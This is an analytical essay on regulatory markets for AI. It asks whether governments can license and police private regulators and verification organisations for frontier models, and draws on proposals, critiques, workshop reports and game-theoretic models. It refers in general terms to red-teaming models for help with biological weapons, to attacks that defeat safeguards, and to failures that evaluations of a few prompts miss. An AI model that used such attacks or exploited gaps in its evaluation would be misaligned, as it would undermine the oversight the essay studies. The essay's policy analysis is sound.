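# Whether governments can supervise licensed private AI regulators without the expertise they lack

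## What regulatory markets delegate, and the objection that expertise is still needed

In a regulatory market, companies must buy oversight from private organisations that a government licenses and holds to goals it has set. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, developed the general idea in her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*. She then applied it to artificial intelligence with Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded its competitor Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), a preprint first released in December 2019, sketched the approach and applied it to commercial drones. The journal version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), extended it to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

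Virginia ordered a formal study of a related scheme in April 2026 and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The idea appeals largely because most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and a private regulator may be able to hire some of them where a ministry cannot. Critics reply that a government needs much of the same knowledge to choose a private regulator well, or to notice that one has become too lenient.

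### The two deficits

Hadfield and Clark designed the scheme to fix two faults in existing AI governance. One, which they call the technical deficit, is that laws and guidelines require AI systems to be "fair" or "robust" without specifying what the systems must do. They contrast this with Canada's rules for soft toys, under which a toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees to a flame, catches fire within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Nobody has written a comparable test for fairness in an AI system. Statisticians have several measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy them all at once.

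Governments in Europe and North America have mostly hoped that industry standards bodies would supply the detailed requirements, but Hadfield and Clark doubt that they will. The main international standard for managing AI systems requires a business to adopt objectives such as fairness and to assess its own impacts, which leaves the technical content to the business. Hadfield and Clark see a democratic deficit as the deeper problem, because the committees that write such standards consist largely of engineers employed by the companies that will adopt them, and voters control neither the committees nor the companies. This did little harm when engineers wrote rules for steam boilers in the 1830s, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But how much bias to tolerate in a hiring system is a political question, and they want a government to answer it.

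The meaning of "technical deficit" has changed since Hadfield and Clark used it for missing detail in the rules. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, from the University of Toronto centre that Hadfield used to direct, uses it to mean that regulators may lack the expertise to assess advanced systems. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, trace it to governments' limited access to knowledge that AI companies hold and often treat as proprietary. These problems need different remedies. A private regulator can clearly supply missing detail, but it is much less clear that hiring one helps a government that has nobody able to assess an AI system, because that government must then assess the private regulator.

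### How the scheme works

The model has three actors: a government, private regulators (which may be companies or nonprofits) and the businesses they regulate, here AI developers. The government requires each developer to contract with a licensed private regulator and pay it a fee. The regulator then writes requirements for that developer and checks that the developer meets them. Its authority comes partly from the contract and partly from the government, which permits it to impose requirements and collect fines.

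The government licenses several private regulators in each field, and developers may choose among them and switch. Hadfield and Clark intend the regulators to compete only on cost and efficiency. They should not end up competing on strictness, because each must show that its methods, which it chooses itself, achieve the outcome targets set by the government. A target may be a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. A public supervising agency evaluates a private regulator's methods before licensing it and audits the results afterwards. If the results fall short, the agency can attach conditions to the licence, suspend it or revoke it.

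A private regulator's licence may be narrow. In Clark and Hadfield's drone example, it might at first cover only one class of AI model and one kind of weakness, and the regulator could apply to widen it later. A private regulator could also hold licences from several countries or cities, each with its own targets.

The division of labour is easiest to see in the example of self-driving cars, which appears in both versions of the proposal.

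| Task | Who does it | With self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
| Setting outcome targets | Government | Fixes a maximum accident rate |
| Granting licences | Supervising agency | Judges beforehand whether a private regulator's system can keep accidents below that rate |
| Writing detailed rules | Private regulator | Decides which driving behaviour is too risky |
| Devising test methods | Private regulator | Builds software that finds such behaviour in data from the vehicles |
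| Daily checking | Private regulator | Monitors the data and demands risk assessments from the carmaker |
| Detecting lax regulators | Supervising agency | Tracks accidents and works out how far one private regulator contributes to an excess |
| Withdrawing licences | Supervising agency | Suspends or revokes the licence of a private regulator that fails |

A private regulator is lax if it passes developers it should have failed, whether from leniency or lack of skill. The supervising agency has to catch both kinds, and an honest but incompetent regulator may be harder to spot because it believes its own results and has nothing to hide.

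For frontier models, the government's share of the work looks more demanding. Hadfield and Clark describe a market in red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can be made to do. Their example concerns the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, and it creates an expert group to decide which companies qualify. The target is a principle that the company's work must warrant "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to state-of-the-art attempts to extract help with certain toxins. The expert group must judge what counts as high confidence and as state of the art, and keep judging as methods change. Hadfield and Clark expect the principle to develop into more specific requirements or metrics over time. Until then,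 the scheme depends on a public panel that knows enough about red-teaming to tell good work from bad.

### Two voluntary variants

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked in the White House science office, proposed an optional version of the scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer may opt in to oversight by a licensed private body, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year. In return, the developer receives a liability shield, which protects it from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, unless the developer has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

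A government commission would license the private bodies and review them periodically. Ball gives it some technical expertise, with seats for officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement and standards agency, and for members appointed from outside government. It would have no broad power to make rules. Its strongest power would be to revoke a private body's licence, which would remove the shield from every developer that body had certified. Ball hopes that this will keep careful developers away from a private body known to be lenient. The threat works only if developers expect the commission to recognise negligent oversight. Ball's proposal also starts without numerical outcome targets, though Ball suggests that lawmakers could add them once there are better data on harms. In the early years, the commission would therefore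 have to judge conduct without such targets.

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, promotes a version of regulatory markets built on independent verification organizations, or IVOs. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the government sets outcomes after hearing from the public, and licensed IVOs work out technical criteria and verify the models of developers who volunteer. A verified developer earns a seal of approval, and a state may add protection from lawsuits. An IVO often has narrower powers than a private regulator in Hadfield and Clark's model because it has no authority over developers who don't volunteer.

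An IVO loses its licence if it loses its independence from industry. Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Freedman, add two grounds for revocation: a misleading verification plan, and methods that technological change has made obsolete. These grounds require quite different knowledge from the government. An accountant can find out who owns an IVO and who pays it, but somebody in the supervising agency has to know the current methods to decide that an IVO's own are obsolete.

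### Weil's objection

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (July 2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, grants that governments understand frontier models less well than the companies building them. But he argues that licensing private verifiers recreates the problem elsewhere.

1. Governments hand AI oversight to private regulators because they lack the expertise to do it themselves.
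2. Developers choose and pay their private regulators, so leniency wins business.
3. The market therefore stays honest only if a public body finds the lax regulators and removes their licences.
4. Finding them takes enough expertise to second-guess technical judgments, and enough independence to withstand pressure from powerful firms.
5. If a government could reliably field such a body, much of the reason to outsource would disappear.
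6. If it could not, it would be licensing private regulators that it is unable to police.

Conclusion: a regulatory market does not release a government from needing the expertise whose absence was the reason for creating the market.

Weil states the first five steps explicitly, and the sixth follows from the third and fourth. The essay then proposes replacing fee-paid verifiers with liability insurers, but the objection does not depend on that proposal.

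Steps 2 and 3 are common ground. Clark and Hadfield had already drawn the same lesson from the credit rating agencies, private firms that were paid by the issuers whose securities they graded and that gave top marks to mortgage securities before the crash of 2008. Without strong oversight, they wrote, private regulators might compete only by lowering their standards. They cite research on one agency, Standard & Poor's, which lost standing after it had to withdraw faulty ratings and then recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its rivals. Fathom is more hopeful and expects a "race to the top", in which developers seek out respected verifiers because customers value the seal. Weil answers that much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people other than the developer and its customers, so customers have too little reason to insist on a strict verifier. That seems right for the gravest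 risks, though a bank buying an AI system for its own use may well care how strictly it was tested.

The proponents have most to say about step 1, because a shortage of experts was never their only reason to delegate. Hadfield and Clark argue that even a government able to recruit top engineers would be bad at inventing new tools for oversight, since public employees have neither the incentives nor the financial backing to take such risks. They want a market mainly to draw investment into those tools. Ball goes further and does not count hiring among the problems peculiar to government. Ball notes that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes found able staff despite fixed pay scales and slow recruitment. Ball opposes a single public regulator because government adopts new technology slowly, Congress funds agencies unreliably, developers are reluctant to share commercial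 secrets with the state, and many interest groups would lobby one central office.

These replies weaken step 5. A government with excellent AI staff might still want private companies to invent the tests, and Weil's phrase "much of the reason" leaves room for that. The replies don't weaken step 6, because having several good motives for licensing private regulators doesn't help a government that lacks the staff to police them. Ball's observation about the safety institutes offers an answer, but it fits poorly with the usual case for delegation, since it treats the expertise gap as tolerable because governments can hire experts.

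Step 4 is the least settled. How much technical judgment an agency needs depends on what it can observe. With cars, it can count crashes without evaluating the software. Nobody can count the biological attacks that a model did not make possible, so for that risk the agency has to examine the quality of the private regulator's work.

### What the proponents concede

Hadfield and Clark accept much of this objection. They write that governments will still need more in-house technical expertise to oversee private regulators, and that the difficulty of recruiting experts "might be mitigated" but "will not be eliminated". They also write that the scheme may cost the public less than full government regulation, because developers' fees pay for some of the work, but that legislators will still have to fund robust oversight.

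The concession about expertise is new to the 2026 journal version. In the preprint, Clark and Hadfield discussed failures of competition, capture by industry, political pressure after accidents and free-riding among governments. They warned that regulation is only as good as the capacity and willingness of governments to regulate, and asked for agencies with a budget and the strength to resist capture. They did not list recruiting technical staff as a remaining problem. For the journal version, they also revised the passage on licensing, which had discussed keeping the market competitive, to add that governments must develop the technical expertise to evaluate what private regulators achieve.

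Neither version estimates how many experts a supervising agency would need, or what kind. The main reason to think the burden would be lighter is that the agency would oversee five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps a thousand companies. Having fewer organizations to oversee may reduce the amount of work, but it does not show that the work is easier.

A workshop on putting regulatory markets into practice, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute held with 33 experts in April 2024, reached a similar view. The institute's summary of the workshop report names three areas that need further development: government capacity, market infrastructure and an implementation strategy. Government capacity includes clearer goals for safe AI, stronger technical expertise and more responsive processes for overseeing private regulators. The finding is hard to attribute to hostility, because the workshop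 was meant to advance the idea and took place at the institute Hadfield had led. It also suggests that governments need to build up their expertise as part of preparing for a regulatory market.

Proponents and critics therefore agree that some expertise must stay in government, but they disagree about how much, and about whether a government that can acquire that much could just as well regulate AI itself.

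### Designing, carrying out and judging a test

Part of the disagreement comes from using the word "expertise" for three different abilities. In the bioweapons example, designing a test means deciding which attacks on the model's safeguards and which steps in making a toxin to try, and what result would show that the model gives a would-be attacker real help. Carrying out a test means running those attempts on a particular model, recording what happens, and repeating the process when the developer releases the next model. Judging a test means deciding, from the finished work, whether a pass shows that the model is safe or only that the tester did not look hard enough.

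Under delegation, private regulators carry out nearly all the tests and design most of them, while the supervising agency judges them. Carrying out tests takes the most hours, and those hours grow with every new model, so delegation could save the agency many staff. It might manage with a few dozen people where a full public regulator would need hundreds (the figures are only illustrative). If Weil's fifth step means that a body able to judge tests could also carry them all out, it is too strong, because a body can have the expertise to judge tests without enough staff to run them all.

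Judging a private regulator's work sometimes takes less knowledge than designing its tests. An agency can establish that a regulator skipped half the tests in its own plan, or that a developer owns a share in it, even if no one on the agency's staff could have devised those tests. Staff without that expertise would miss other faults. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a workshop held in Paris in February 2026, reports panelists' complaint that typical evaluations try a system on a handful of prompts, whereas real failures can emerge over conversations of hundreds of turns. A private regulator could run a short test of that kind correctly, document it fully and pass a model that later goes wrong. To object, the agency's reviewer would have to know that long conversations matter and what a test of them should look like, which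 is most of the knowledge needed to design one.

Clark and Hadfield's drone example supports the same conclusion. It concerns adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters an image or other input so that an AI system misreads it. They write that securing a system against such attacks takes the same levels of expert analysis as building AI systems, and they mention proposed defences that other researchers later showed could fail. The surest way to find out that such a defence is bad is to break it. Clark and Hadfield therefore suggest that governments stress-test private regulators' procedures by attempting attacks of their own. An agency doing this would design and run tests on a smaller scale than the private regulators, but it would need at least as much skill.

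Self-driving cars are at the other end. The agency can judge a private regulator by its clients' crashes, and it mostly needs the statistical skill to tell a lax regulator from one whose clients happen to drive on more dangerous roads. Most uses of AI probably fall somewhere between the cars and the drones. The worst dangers of frontier models are closer to the drones, because oversight is meant to prevent the harm from happening even once. A supervising agency for those models could be small, but its reviewers would have to come from the same short supply of specialists as the private regulators' own staff, some of whom Ball expects to come from the frontier developers.

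## Whether a few regulators are easier to supervise than many developers

Delegation might still make the supervising agency's job easier, even if it has to hire its reviewers from the same small pool of specialists as the private regulators. Proponents say the agency would have fewer organisations to watch and better information about them, and that private regulators would help police one another.

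### The proponents' case

Hadfield and Clark expect the agency to supervise five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies, which could also let it learn more from each inspection. Suppose there are ten regulators with 100 clients each. A private regulator will probably use much the same methods on all its clients, so an agency that finds a flaw in those methods learns something about 100 developers at once. The agency can also credibly threaten to withdraw a private regulator's licence, because doing so would not take any product away from the public, whereas governments seldom shut down a large technology company.

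Hadfield and Clark also expect the agency to be better informed, because several private regulators would give it several sources of data and industry expertise. It would therefore depend less on what any one organisation chose to tell it. Private regulators would also have a commercial reason to watch each other, since a strict one could protect its market share by exposing a competitor that wins business by being lenient.

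Hadfield and Freedman describe a system in which the private sector supplies technical expertise and the state supplies legitimacy, mandatory baselines, liability rules and licences. One of their precedents is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private nonprofit that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. If AI oversight worked the same way, a government could hold experts to account without matching their knowledge.

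### Counting the work

When thousands of businesses build or adapt a type of AI, such as hiring software, an agency has far fewer organizations to supervise if it oversees private regulators instead. Some of its duties depend on the number of regulators and hardly at all on how many clients they have, so these duties cost far less with ten regulators than with 1,000. For example, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists what an oversight body should review in every IVO, including staff qualifications, conflicts of interest and the handling of confidential information.

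Their list also includes the accuracy of an IVO's reports, and checking those takes more work as the number of assessments grows. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should cover one version of a system in one setting, so an updated model needs a fresh review. An agency that checked every finding would have about as much to read as if it regulated the developers itself. The agency saves effort only by checking a sample. That works well if a private regulator treats all its clients alike, but a sample is likely to miss leniency toward one or two important clients.

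There may also be more than five or ten private regulators. Connecticut's pilot law allows at most five IVOs, but Kalkar and colleagues expect IVOs to range from established firms to individual consultancies. They too favour narrow licences, so that an IVO approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms could not also assess cyber capabilities. The agency would then have to supervise many licences in fields that require different knowledge.

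Competition between methods means the agency needs broader knowledge. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three audit the data used to train a system, three run statistical tests on its output, and the seventh asks panels of people, similar to juries, to judge whether the system treats different groups fairly. Hadfield and Clark regard this variety as a benefit because it lets the market discover better tools. But an agency supervising all seven firms has to know when each method fails, whereas a public regulator could choose one method and hire people who understand it.

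For frontier models, using licensed regulators may not reduce the number of organizations the government has to supervise. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require assessments by licensed IVOs every six months. Only a handful of companies are large enough to fall under such rules. If there were five, the federal bill would produce ten assessments a year, and five competing IVOs would do two each. The agency would supervise five IVOs instead of five developers, and its reviewers would still have to understand the developers' models to judge the IVOs' work.

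Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a competitive market of regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop some kind of AI, because each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. They expect a global market to support more regulators than a national one could. That should help in fields with many developers in many countries. It helps much less with frontier models, because a regulator that expands abroad will find few additional frontier developers. The regulator could take on clients with simpler systems, but the agency would learn little from that work about how well it tests the most capable models.

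Smaller countries are an exception. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a less wealthy country could rely on the oversight that richer countries already carry out, and license the private regulators those countries have approved. The smaller country would then need less expertise, provided that at least one of the richer countries has enough.

### Whether the sources are independent

In the basic scheme, each developer contracts with one regulator for a given kind of risk, so even with several regulators, the agency has only one regulator's account of any particular model. The agency can compare regulators, for example by their clients' accident rates. It gets a second account of a model when the developer switches regulators and the new one examines the same system. Switching therefore provides some check, although a developer looking for leniency will choose its second regulator with that in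 mind.

The evidence behind these accounts may also come from the developer. Kalkar and colleagues report that frontier companies hold most of the data, logs and model access needed for an evaluation, and largely control what outsiders assess and publish. If a developer withholds the same record from every regulator it hires, hiring another regulator will not reveal the omission.

Shared training and social ties create a further risk. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with frontier companies' staff and contractors. Drawing on research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, they warn that people who move in the same circles and think alike about AI risk could form a "monoculture". Five regulators that recruited from such a pool might all pass a model because they all missed the same danger. An agency without its own expertise would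 probably take their agreement as strong evidence of safety.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also suggests that auditors who lack some of the necessary skills form consortia or use subcontractors. Both ideas are sensible, but they conflict when specialists are scarce. Cooling-off periods temporarily shrink the pool, and consortia may put the same few specialists to work for several supposed competitors. An agency would have to check who did the work, as well as who holds the licence, to know how many independent opinions it had.

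### What rivals can expose

Mutual monitoring depends on what competitors can see. Kalkar and colleagues propose confidentiality agreements and controlled-access environments to protect developers' secrets. The developer and the oversight body would get an IVO's full report, and the public would get a short statement of the result and its limits. These protections may be necessary to persuade developers to open their systems, but they leave a rival IVO with little to examine.

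A publicly released model is the most promising case. A rival regulator could find an attack that defeats the model's safeguards and give it to the agency, whose staff could confirm that it works even if they could never have invented it. Competition can therefore reduce the skill that the agency needs. But a successful attack doesn't show that the original regulator was lax, because new attacks appear constantly and even a careful regulator will miss some. To assign blame, the agency has to know which attacks a competent examiner would have tried when the original regulator passed the model. If the attack extracts information about biological weapons, the agency also has to judge whether that information would really help someone make one.

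A regulator's commercial motive to report a lax competitor is also less reliable than it seems. A strict regulator that is losing clients can report its competitor or become more lenient itself. Leniency brings the clients back sooner, and a reputation for denouncing other regulators' certificates may put developers off. Hadfield and Clark list collusion between regulators among the ways competition might fail. Licensing more regulators would make collusion harder, but it would also give the government more regulators to supervise.

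The agency also has to tell sound complaints from unsound ones, because a regulator may exaggerate a competitor's mistakes for the same commercial reasons that lead it to report real ones. If the agency can't, regulators have little reason to report real mistakes and can exaggerate at little risk. Rivals are most useful to an agency that already has some competence, because they tell it where to look.

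FINRA is a weak precedent for this part of the argument. It shows that one private body can stand between a public agency and thousands of firms, which supports the argument from numbers. But a single body for a whole industry has no competitor that could expose its failures or give the public agency a basis for comparison. FINRA also doesn't show that the state can leave technical matters to others, since Hadfield and Freedman themselves want governments to revoke the licences of IVOs whose methods have become obsolete.

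### How much to recheck, and how well

The number of experts the agency needs depends partly on how much they know. A simple model can illustrate this, though its figures are invented and it does not come from any of the proposals.

A private regulator chooses whether to carry out an assessment strictly or laxly. Being lax gains it g, through extra fees or avoided work. The agency rechecks the assessment with probability p. When it rechecks, it detects lax work with probability d and wrongly judges sound work to be lax with probability f. If the agency judges the work to be lax, the regulator loses its licence, a loss of L.

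A lax regulator can therefore expect g − pdL, and a strict one can expect −pfL. Strictness pays only if

g ≤ p(d − f)L

The size of the agency's staff mostly determines p, the share of work that it can recheck. The staff's knowledge determines d and f. Regulators' incentive to be strict depends on the difference between d and f. An agency that condemns everything has a high d, but its f is just as high, so it gives regulators no reason to be strict.

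Suppose a regulator would gain $2 million by being lax, and losing its licence would cost it $20 million. For the inequality to hold, p(d − f) must then be at least 0.1.

| Agency | d | f | Share of work it must recheck | Expected loss to a strict regulator at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.7 | 0.1 | About 17% | About $0.33 million |
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% | $2 million |
| Unable to tell lax work from sound | 0.3 | 0.3 | No share is enough | Not applicable |

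With 1,000 assessments a year, the skilled agency must recheck about 167 and the weak one 500. The weak agency also treats strict regulators much worse, because each expects to lose $2 million through mistaken findings, as much as it could have gained by being lax. Some careful firms might therefore stay out of the market.

If d equals f, the right-hand side is zero however large L is. A government can't make up for complete ignorance with harsher penalties, because the penalties would fall equally on strict and lax regulators. A larger L does help a partly competent agency, but only if the agency is willing to impose it. Hadfield and Clark say that the threat of losing a licence is realistic only if developers can move to another regulator fairly easily. In a market with two or three regulators, an agency may hesitate to close one. If agencies followed through only half the time, the skilled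 agency in the example would have to recheck about 33% of the work and the weak one all of it.

The agency may be able to recheck every assessment of frontier models because there are so few. With ten assessments a year, p could be 1, and the inequality would hold as long as d exceeded f by 0.1. But achieving even this modest margin requires reviewers who can recognise a poor frontier assessment, and the agency would not gain such reviewers by supervising fewer organisations.

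In fields with many developers, an agency can partly make up for shallow knowledge by rechecking many of a regulator's assessments before deciding whether to withdraw its licence. In the model, the agency withdraws the licence after one bad recheck. If it instead rechecked thirty assessments and withdrew the licence when it condemned ten or more, even the weak agency would have about an 82% chance of catching a regulator that was lax in all thirty, and only about a 6% chance of wrongly punishing one that was consistently strict. That is better than the skilled agency does with a single recheck.

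This result depends on the reviewers' mistakes being independent. If nobody at the agency knows about a kind of failure, such as harm that emerges only in very long conversations, all thirty rechecks will miss it. The result also depends on having thirty assessments, which a frontier IVO completing two a year would take fifteen years to produce.

The inequality covers one period and assumes a risk-neutral regulator, one that cares only about its average gain or loss. A regulator that feared ruin would need fewer rechecks to keep it strict, but would also be quicker to leave a market in which the agency often made mistakes. The model also assumes that laxity is a choice. An honest but incompetent regulator will not respond to the threat, so the agency has to find and remove it.

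Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, found something similar with a model in which users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules or cut corners. Regulators receive the same income from adoption whether or not they enforce the rules. Since enforcement costs money, they always do better by cutting corners, and harsher punishments for unsafe developers change nothing because regulators don't apply them. The inequality above concerns punishing regulators rather than developers, but in both cases punishment fails when nobody can tell a careful regulator from a careless one.

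Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, users could see regulators' reputations and refuse to trust systems overseen by bad ones. This produced effective regulation as long as enforcement was not too expensive. In the second, the government rewarded regulators that caught unsafe developers. This helped somewhat if the AI system was not too risky for users, but regulators can earn the reward only while there are still unsafe developers to catch.

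### Bounties and vigilant incentives

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, studied such rewards in a model of regulatory markets. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), calls the private regulators "auditors" but keeps the same structure. The model has 50 private regulators, 50 developers and a government that decides how to pay the regulators. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy more successful members of their own group and occasionally try something new. The researchers calculated how much time the two groups spend in each combination of strategies over the long run.

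In Bova and colleagues' model, pairs of developers race to bring a new AI capability to market. A developer that neglects safety moves faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example) but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. If a regulator catches an unsafe developer, that developer must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Bova and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for the range of risk in which competition drives developers to be unsafe even though society would be better off if they were safe. With a speed advantage of 1.5, this zone runs from a disaster risk of roughly 33% to roughly 78%.

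A high-quality private regulator invests in staff and tools and catches unsafe developers 60% of the time, while a low-quality one catches none but earns one more unit of profit. Developers can see which kind they face before they decide how to behave, so they may always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only under a high-quality regulator. The government can't directly tell the two kinds apart, so a flat payment to all regulators would leave low quality more profitable.

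Bova and colleagues therefore compare two conditional payments. A regulator receives a bounty each time it catches an unsafe developer. (The journal version calls bounties "adversarial incentives".) Under a vigilant incentive, every regulator receives a payment, and the government takes it back from those that fail to catch an unsafe developer. The table applies their formulas to a payment of 1.2 units.

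| How developers behave | Bounty: high-quality regulator | Bounty: low-quality regulator | Vigilant: high-quality regulator | Vigilant: low-quality regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row explains most of the results. When a high-quality regulator arrives, these developers become safe, so the regulator has nobody to catch and earns no bounty to cover what it paid for good tools. In the long run, regulators stop investing and developers in the dilemma zone remain unsafe. Spending more on bounties doesn't help. Even a mixture with vigilant incentives fails if bounties make up 20% of it, though it can still work at 10%.

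Vigilant incentives reward a high-quality regulator for preventing unsafe behaviour, and take the payment away from a low-quality one when its clients behave unsafely. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of quality, which is one unit here. Many regulators in the dilemma zone then invest in quality, and unsafe behaviour becomes less common. It doesn't disappear, because once all developers are safe, a low-quality regulator keeps the whole payment without doing any work (first row of the table). Regulators then drift back to low quality, and some developers return to unsafe behaviour.

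Bova and colleagues also varied the number of players. Reducing the regulators from 50 to ten made no difference, although they warn in the journal version that fewer regulators would probably invest if the model included direct competition between them. Reducing the developers to ten made their behaviour more erratic and left fewer high-quality regulators in the dilemma zone. Vigilant incentives still lowered risk, but Bova concludes that auditing might no longer be enough to protect society from large companies' systems. The incentive is therefore weakest when there are few developers, as in the market for frontier models.

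The model also assumes that the government discovers every unsafe developer that a low-quality regulator missed, which is why that regulator earns zero in the last row. If the government discovers only some of them, a payment of 1.2 still leaves the high-quality regulator with 0.2, but the low-quality one keeps its payment whenever the government misses the failure. High quality pays better only if the government discovers more than about 83% of the failures. If it discovers half, the payment must rise above 2 units. If the government also takes payments back from some high-quality regulators by mistake, the payment multiplied by the difference between the discovery rate and the mistake rate must exceed the extra cost of quality. This is the same condition as the earlier inequality, with the payment in place of the licence.

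The journal version similarly concludes that a large enough fine for negligence drives out nearly all low-quality regulators, but that good ones must rarely have to pay it, or nobody would take part in the market. It adds that the government's task is easier if good evaluation is very expensive, because the government may then be able to tell who is equipped to do it before any audit. That could expose a firm with too few staff or too little computing power, but not one that has enough of both and uses them badly.

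Bova and colleagues also compare the market with direct regulation, and favour the market. A government regulator would eliminate unsafe behaviour throughout the dilemma zone, but it would also slow developers when the risks were low enough that society would prefer speed. Private regulators stop investing in many of those cases, which limits the unwanted delay. The researchers assume that the government would detect unsafe behaviour as often as the best private regulators do. Because neither side of the comparison includes a government that lacks expertise, their result can't show that a market makes up for that lack.

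Bova and colleagues acknowledge that vigilant incentives require a government that knows about the most advanced AI systems in use. The government must also monitor developers independently to find out what private regulators have missed. Bova and colleagues called this monitoring "likely essential" in the preprint but dropped "likely" in the journal version.

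## What a government must know to set outcome targets

In the model built by Bova and colleagues, every developer is either safe or unsafe, and the meaning of those words is taken as given. A real government has to define them before it can reward or punish a private regulator based on how well it tells the two apart. In a regulatory market, the government does this by setting outcome targets. The idea comes from outcome-based (or performance-based) regulation, in which the law sets a result and leaves the method open. A prescriptive building code might require a gap of a certain width behind the outer wall, whereas an outcome-based code requires only that the wall keep water out. The regulated company usually chooses the method, but Hadfield and Clark would give that choice to an independent private regulator.

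Hadfield argues in *Private Governance*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that governments should decide what level of risk is acceptable and markets should work out what companies technically have to do to stay within it. The host offered two sample goals: AI systems must not enable the development of bioweapons, and autonomous vehicles must be safer than human drivers. Setting either goal doesn't seem to require an engineer. Engineering can't settle how many road deaths a country should accept in exchange for mobility, and a legislature that leaves the question to engineers has avoided its job. But a supervising agency can't use goals stated this way to decide whether a particular private regulator should keep its licence.

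### From road safety to a crash rate

To make a public value enforceable, somebody has to choose a quantity that stands for it, a threshold for that quantity, and a test of whether a company has met the threshold. For self-driving cars, the value is road safety and the obvious quantity is crashes per mile. The government must decide whether a minor crash counts the same as a fatal one, whether to include crashes that another driver caused, and which human drivers to use for comparison.

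Comparing average crash rates is a reasonable way to set a safety target, but it can mislead when a self-driving fleet and human drivers use different mixes of roads. Suppose human drivers crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities, and drive half their miles on each. Their average is 2.5 crashes per million miles. A self-driving fleet crashes 20% more often than they do on each kind of road, at rates of 1.2 and 4.8, but drives 80% of its miles on motorways, so its average is 1.92. The fleet would pass as 23% safer than human drivers, although it is more dangerous on both kinds of road.

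A competent statistician would catch this mistake, and transport departments employ statisticians. Setting the threshold is a more political choice, but it also requires technical knowledge. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could limit congestion as well as accidents. A car programmed to brake whenever a hazard is uncertain may cause fewer accidents but longer queues. Voters can reasonably decide how to trade one against the other, but ministers need to know roughly how much delay each avoided crash would add, or they may set a pair of limits that no car can meet.

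Self-driving cars are still the easiest of the three cases because a crash is itself a harm, though deaths may be too rare to judge a small fleet by. The other two targets in the table don't measure harm directly.

| Stage | Self-driving cars | Biological misuse | Chinese generative AI standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public value | Safe roads | No help for would-be bioterrorists | Content that respects the law and official values |
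| Quantity | Crashes per mile | Success of expert attacks on the model | Share of test questions that the model refuses |
| Threshold | A maximum rate | "High confidence" that the model is not vulnerable | At least 95% on one set, at most 5% on the other |
| Test | Count crashes | Any method that the expert group accepts | Put the questions to the model |
| Main technical judgement | Finding a fair comparison | Giving the key words a meaning | Finding questions that represent the harm |

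### A principle for biological misuse

Under Hadfield and Clark's licensing principle, the expert group that licenses red-teaming companies decides what "high confidence", "not vulnerable" and "state-of-the-art" mean. The toxins the principle covers are easier to specify, because a government can adopt an official American list. But the test is whether attacks on a model could increase the "baseline" ability of non-state actors to produce those toxins. To measure what the model adds, someone must first find out what a person could already do with textbooks and a search engine.

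Suppose a company tries 300 attacks on a model and all of them fail. If these were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would give 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of such attacks succeed, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. But even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random, because they learn from their failures and copy what has worked for others. Two honest experts could therefore disagree about whether the same 300 failures are enough for the model to pass.

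Part of their disagreement would be political. Hadfield and Clark don't want industry standards committees to decide questions like how much risk of a biological attack a society should tolerate. Under their principle, specialists answer that question whenever they decide how much confidence is enough. The specialists would at least belong to a public licensing agency, so legislators would have somebody to hold responsible. But legislators would struggle to notice the specialists becoming more permissive from year to year unless the specialists explained their decisions in terms that outsiders could compare.

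### China's refusal rates

The Chinese government has tried the opposite approach. Its rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to follow "core socialist values" and to avoid discrimination, misinformation and threats to national security. The country's standards administration turned these duties into tests. According to Hadfield and Clark, a developer must assemble a library of at least 10,000 keywords, a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking generated content, and two further banks of at least 500 questions each. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one of these last two banks and no more than 5% in the other.

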